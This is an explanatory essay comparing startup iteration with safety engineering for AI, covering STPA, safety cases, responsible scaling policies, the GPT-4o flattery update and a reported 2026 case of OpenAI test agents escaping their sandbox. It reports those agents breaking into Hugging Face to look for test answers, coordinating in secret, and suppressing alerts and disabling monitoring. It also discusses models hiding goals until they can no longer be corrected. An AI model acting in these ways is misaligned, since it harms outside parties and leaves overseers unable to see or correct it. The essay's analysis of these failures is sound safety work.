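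Congress ended the Civil Aeronautics Board's control over airline routes and fares but kept the safety rules, and new airlines soon appeared. Safety rules can therefore coexist with competition, particularly if they exempt small companies, as SB 1047 and SB 53 both did. Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed SB 1047, which they would have had little reason to do if they had expected it to protect them from competitors.

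The MONITOR Act is more open to the charge, because a company that needs permission for each release benefits from experienced lawyers and political connections in Washington. A limit on how fast models improve could also help today's leading companies stay ahead.

So far, though, the companies have mostly sought protection from regulation. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that a framework OpenAI published in June gave much more detail on overriding state laws than on measuring safety. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have helped fund Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million that opposes strict state AI laws.

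Safety campaigners and companies share some staff and donors, but they have often opposed each other on these laws. Encode sponsored SB 1047 against OpenAI's wishes and attacked Anthropic's draft two years later. The treaty is the hardest proposal to explain as a favour to the leading companies, because it would end their most important line of work.

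## Startup iteration and safety engineering

A regulator with the power to block dangerous models still needs a way to identify them. Startups usually find a product's faults by releasing it early and watching how people use it, and then fix them. Safety engineers look for hazards before anyone uses the product, and expect its maker to show that it is safe.

Mark Zuckerberg made "move fast and break things" Facebook's motto and kept it until 2014. Eric Ries turned this approach into a method in *The Lean Startup* (2011), which advised founders to build the simplest version of a product they could learn from, measure how customers responded and then change it. This is sensible for a photo-sharing app, because nobody knows in advance what people will like and a broken button does little harm. Ted Chiang thought the same ethos had shaped Silicon Valley's picture of superintelligence.

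An aircraft manufacturer must convince a government authority that a new airliner is safe before it carries passengers, and a nuclear operator needs a licence before it loads fuel. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) dates safety engineering to around the Second World War, when military operators noticed that many accidents came from avoidable design flaws. Aviation also learns from failure, since investigators study each crash and regulators change the rules afterwards, but manufacturers must establish that a wing is strong enough before passengers fly on the aircraft.

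### Hazard analysis and the safety case

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) because complicated machines can cause accidents even when every part works as designed. Her colleague Thomas (2024) teaches it with the example of a spacecraft coming in to land. Its legs shake as they unfold, and a sensor registers this as touchdown. The computer then switches off the thrusters, and the craft falls and crashes. NASA thinks it probably lost the Mars Polar Lander this way in 1999.

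The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the analysis into four steps. Suppose a dental practice wants an AI agent to find duplicate patient records and a receptionist to approve each deletion.

1. The engineers name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the loss is an injury to a patient, and the hazard is that a dentist cannot see the patient's allergies.
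2. They draw a diagram of who controls what, and what information comes back. The receptionist can approve a deletion or stop the agent, and the agent can change the database. The receptionist knows about the database only from the agent's summaries.
3. They ask how each instruction could be unsafe. Someone might fail to give it, give it when it does harm, give it at the wrong time, or let it continue for too long or too short a time. The receptionist might, for instance, approve the deletion of a record that is not a duplicate.
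4. They work out how that could happen. A father and son have the same name, the summary shows only names, and the receptionist has already approved 200 correct deletions that morning.

A more accurate model might not help, because the receptionist would pay even less attention to it. It would be better to show dates of birth in the summary and keep deleted records for thirty days.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Britain began to require one for every offshore oil platform after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. A dental practice that uses an AI agent to manage its records might make the main claim that no patient will be injured because the agent deleted a record. Two smaller claims would support this. The agent cannot erase anything permanently, which a technician has tested,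 and staff can restore any record within thirty days of its deletion, which they have practised. A reviewer looking for gaps might notice that most patients come every six months, so staff would usually discover a missing record after the thirty days had passed. The practice should therefore keep deleted records for years.

Safety cases can become a paperwork exercise. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official inquiry found that the people responsible for its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for thirty years.

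Researchers have proposed safety cases for advanced AI, but the quality of a safety case depends on how well its developers searched for hazards. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) found that the leading companies' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but no systematic method. He argues that without one, nobody can be confident that a company has not missed a serious risk. In a pilot study of systematic analysis at Google, two engineers working part-time needed only five months to find defects in an online service. The analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents if they had done it at the start. An AI model is harder to analyze because engineers cannot predict everything it might do.

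### OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment

OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment, which means releasing steadily more capable systems and using the experience to make the next one safer. The company once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap, according to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*. If that were right, experience with today's systems would be of little use, and developers should treat those systems more cautiously than their apparent abilities warrant. OpenAI did this in 2019, when it initially withheld its language model GPT-2. It now expects AGI to be one point in a long series of increasingly useful systems, so each release provides lessons for the next and gives society time to adapt.

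Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. He had worked on the release of GPT-2 and considered it an early case of iterative deployment, since OpenAI published larger and larger versions over nine months. He complained that OpenAI now leaned towards releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). A safety case instead puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must show that a product is safe before releasing it.

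Learning from releases works only if someone notices the failures, the damage stays small and the developer can undo it. OpenAI accepted much of this in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The company had let some staff use a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model misbehaved in ways that earlier tests had missed, such as getting around restrictions, so OpenAI suspended access. It turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that follows all of the model's work on a task, because steps that look harmless individually can add up to something nobody would have approved. When OpenAI replayed some earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company restored limited access.

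This is good evidence that developers cannot find every fault before anyone uses a system. But only a limited number of employees were using the model, under supervision. After a public launch, problems are harder to notice. Practitioners told Rismani and colleagues that they had no rigorous way to detect social harm at that stage unless users, journalists or outside auditors reported it.

### The first critical try

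Yudkowsky argued in his 2022 essay "AGI Ruin" that people must align a dangerously capable AI on the "first critical try". Developers can study a weak system's failure and build a better one, but if a superintelligence fails in the way he fears, everyone dies, leaving nobody to try again.

Space engineers have faced a milder form of this problem. In 1982, controllers accidentally sent commands to Viking 1, a lander on Mars, that overwrote the data it used to point its antenna at the Earth. They never regained contact, because any correction would have had to reach the lander through the same antenna. Unlike Viking, a superintelligence with the wrong goal would have a reason to prevent repairs.

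The total risk from repeated releases depends on whether the lessons of one system apply to the next. Suppose a company releases 50 models in turn, and each has a 1% chance of causing an irreversible disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. If the company instead learns enough from each model to halve the risk from the next, the total risk never exceeds about 2%, however many models it releases.

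Gradual progress does not remove the critical try, although OpenAI presents the disagreement as one about whether progress is sudden or gradual. Even if AI improves smoothly, there may be a first system that nobody could stop, just as a river rising by a centimetre an hour can still reach the top of the flood wall at a particular moment. If progress is gradual, though, the system just before the first unstoppable one would be very similar to it, so researchers would have something relevant to study.

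Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, agreed with Yudkowsky that people would have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but argued that they could learn from experiments and failures before then. Researchers can already study flattery, cheating and deception in systems too weak to take over the world.

Early failures may not resemble later ones, mainly because a capable system might hide its faults. If it had goals its makers would want to change, it would do best to behave well until they could no longer change them, so every earlier trial would look like a success. Startups do not face this problem with bugs in a photo-sharing app. Some models can already detect when someone is testing them, so the worry has some empirical basis. OpenAI describes insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Experience is therefore a better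 guide to careless mistakes, which a system has no reason to conceal, than to deliberate deception.

### Responsible scaling policies

A responsible scaling policy combines parts of startup iteration and safety engineering. A company decides in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous and which safeguards each ability requires. If a model develops one of these abilities before the safeguards are ready, the company is supposed to wait until they are, which gives it a commercial reason to prepare them early.

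Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original as a commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels". In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, so it released the model with stricter security and stronger filters.

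Thresholds and safeguards are familiar tools of safety engineering, but AI companies, unlike aircraft manufacturers, set the tests they must pass and may change them. OpenAI made revision a principle of its policy, the Preparedness Framework, so that outdated methods would not become fixed, which is reasonable in a field that changes this fast. But since April 2025 the framework has also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so one company's carelessness could lead OpenAI to lower its own standards.

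On 24 February 2026 Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic (2026) called it a voluntary framework and acknowledged shortcomings in earlier versions. According to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, the company had found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it expected. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, so a precaution listed only among the industry recommendations does not bind Anthropic. The company also promised to publish a list of safety goals, grade its progress on them, and report regularly on risk.

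GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomed the goals and reports, though both still rely largely on what the company chooses to disclose. GovAI feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but on balance it preferred honesty about constraints to promises that nobody would keep. That preference is fair, although dropping a promise also lets a company avoid the embarrassment of breaking it.

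Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had reached version 3.4 by 8 July 2026, less than five months after version 3.0. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes rules for choosing outside reviewers and an appendix of commitments that relate to competitors. California's SB 53 binds large developers to their published plans but lets them change a plan if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

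### What safety engineers object to

Some engineers from older safety disciplines think that AI companies and alignment researchers are both looking for safety in the wrong place. Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology replied to the first *International AI Safety Report* in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025). Following Leveson, Dobbe argues that a model by itself can at most be reliable, and that only a whole system, including the people who use it and the rules they work under, can be safe.

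Reliability is neither sufficient nor always necessary for safety. In the hands of a government that persecutes a minority, a face recognition program that never makes a mistake is more dangerous than one that does. AI weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but aircraft fly safely with them because pilots receive new measurements and train for sudden changes in the weather.

Dobbe also criticises the habit of repairing software after release. Programmers don't face the physical limits that bridge builders do, so they tend to patch a fault with another layer of software instead of redesigning the system that caused it, until nobody understands the whole system. Leveson calls this the curse of flexibility. Dobbe sees large AI models as its most extreme case, with human feedback and output filters as the patches. Since safety requirements depend on how people use a system, he concludes that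 "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, and that hospitals and other critical services may do better with simpler tools.

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had helped analyse the hazards of OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, made a similar argument in 2023. She objected that AI researchers used "safety" to mean alignment with human values. In her view, developers should first define the conditions in which a system is meant to work, as makers of self-driving cars do when they approve a car only for certain roads and speeds. Mylius notes that Khlaaf also proposed using STPA to study hazards that arise when parts of a system interact.

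These criticisms apply well to the dental practice, because its staff know exactly what the agent is for. They are less helpful for a model that might escape its developer's control, whatever its intended use. Yudkowsky would agree with Dobbe that developers cannot make a system safe by patching it, but he thinks the danger lies mainly in the machine's goals, a view Dobbe would consider too narrow. Mylius suggests a way to connect the two views by applying STPA to an untrusted agent working inside an AI company. His diagram includes the monitors, the auditors and the team that can shut the agent down.

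To find out whether AI companies would use such methods, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies between June and August 2022. All of them worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning, and only two were engineers. Most interviews lasted about an hour. The interviewer first asked about the participants' current methods. She then spent about five minutes explaining STPA, using a new surgical technique as an example, and about ten minutes discussing it. She did the same for failure mode and effects analysis, an older method that lists the ways each part can fail and ranks them by severity, likelihood and how easily someone would detect them. She used a car tyre to explain it, and alternated which method she introduced first.

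The participants had no shared definition of risk and used brainstorming, tests and literature reviews. Four of the six companies had formal ethics review, but some companies let teams choose whether to take part. Managers judged product teams by their launches, so anyone who found a problem was holding up a colleague's work. One ethics analyst said that ethics work brought in no revenue and could interfere with a launch.

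Participants strongly agreed that the two methods would give their work a useful structure, but they doubted that their employers would adopt them. One product manager described the methods as "so far from where our engineering culture is at" and thought companies would have to hire a different type of person. Several also wondered how to analyse a large language model, which has no single use.

The study is better evidence about the companies than about the methods. Most participants had only just heard of STPA, and nobody tried it on a real product. People whose job is to find risks may also be more willing than their colleagues to adopt a formal method for it. However, they had direct experience of the pressure to launch, and they described it months before ChatGPT's release made the competition much fiercer.

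### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that most people used in ChatGPT, and it began to praise almost everything. Users posted examples of it being enthusiastic about absurd business ideas and supporting someone who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days later. The company admitted that the model had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous", according to a later lawsuit by the state of Florida, quoted in PPC Land.

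OpenAI explained that it had added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signals that had limited flattery. The update had done well in the usual tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

In some ways iterative deployment worked. Users noticed the fault within days, and OpenAI could restore the previous version. But hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT, so the damage was not limited in advance, and withdrawing an update does not help anyone who has already acted on the model's advice. People noticed this failure because it was so crude, and slightly milder flattery might have gone unnoticed for months.

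A hazard analysis would probably have identified the sycophancy, because researchers had been publishing on it for years and it would have been easy to test for. OpenAI learned from the mistake and promised to let such problems block a release, even when its usual measurements looked good.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The agents got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the legal complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said that the agents had accessed five customer datasets and seemed to be looking for the answers to the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation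 of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that they used an unauthorised shared message board to coordinate the attack.

OpenAI had not released these agents to the public, but the test harmed another company, which had not agreed to take part. Startups expect most damage to come after launch, and safety engineers expect to test before anyone is at risk. Because tests can also cause harm, a developer needs a safety case for its dangerous experiments as well as its products.

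The break-in gives some support to both sides of the argument about early failures. The agents pursued a trivial goal by harmful means that nobody had asked for, much as Omohundro and Bostrom had predicted from theory. If present failures look like the ones people fear from superintelligence, researchers can learn from them. But people discovered and stopped these agents, and a more capable group might have hidden what it did. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. In Leveson's terms, the people in control were relying on information that the agents could change. Iterative deployment cannot work under those conditions, because the developer may never see the failure it is supposed to learn from.

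In its account of the long-running model, published on 20 July, OpenAI defended iterative deployment. It announced the break-in the next day.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office announced the lawsuit in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety practices and of creating a public nuisance, which means interfering with rights the whole community shares. He later wrote that the company "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

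The complaint's most damaging claim is that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during tests, but had disclosed only 27 of them publicly. If this is true, other developers could not learn from most of these incidents. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that the state also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Hazard analysis matters here because a company that has identified a danger using STPA cannot easily claim that it was unforeseen. A company that has not used STPA may have to explain why it did not look for such dangers.

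Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender any profits from them. He also wants each defendant fined up to $2,500 per violation. At that rate, 10,000 violations would cost each defendant at most $25 million, so the order matters more than the fine. An OpenAI spokesman told Boone that the lawsuit singled the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and that OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

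The Decoder reports that Anthropic had described incidents similar to OpenAI's and that METR had documented dozens more across the major developers. This makes OpenAI less unusual, but it also makes the break-in harder to call unforeseeable. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings. American air accident investigators have had a legal right to inspect wreckage and records for decades, whereas METR's three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices with the company's permission, for a total of six days.
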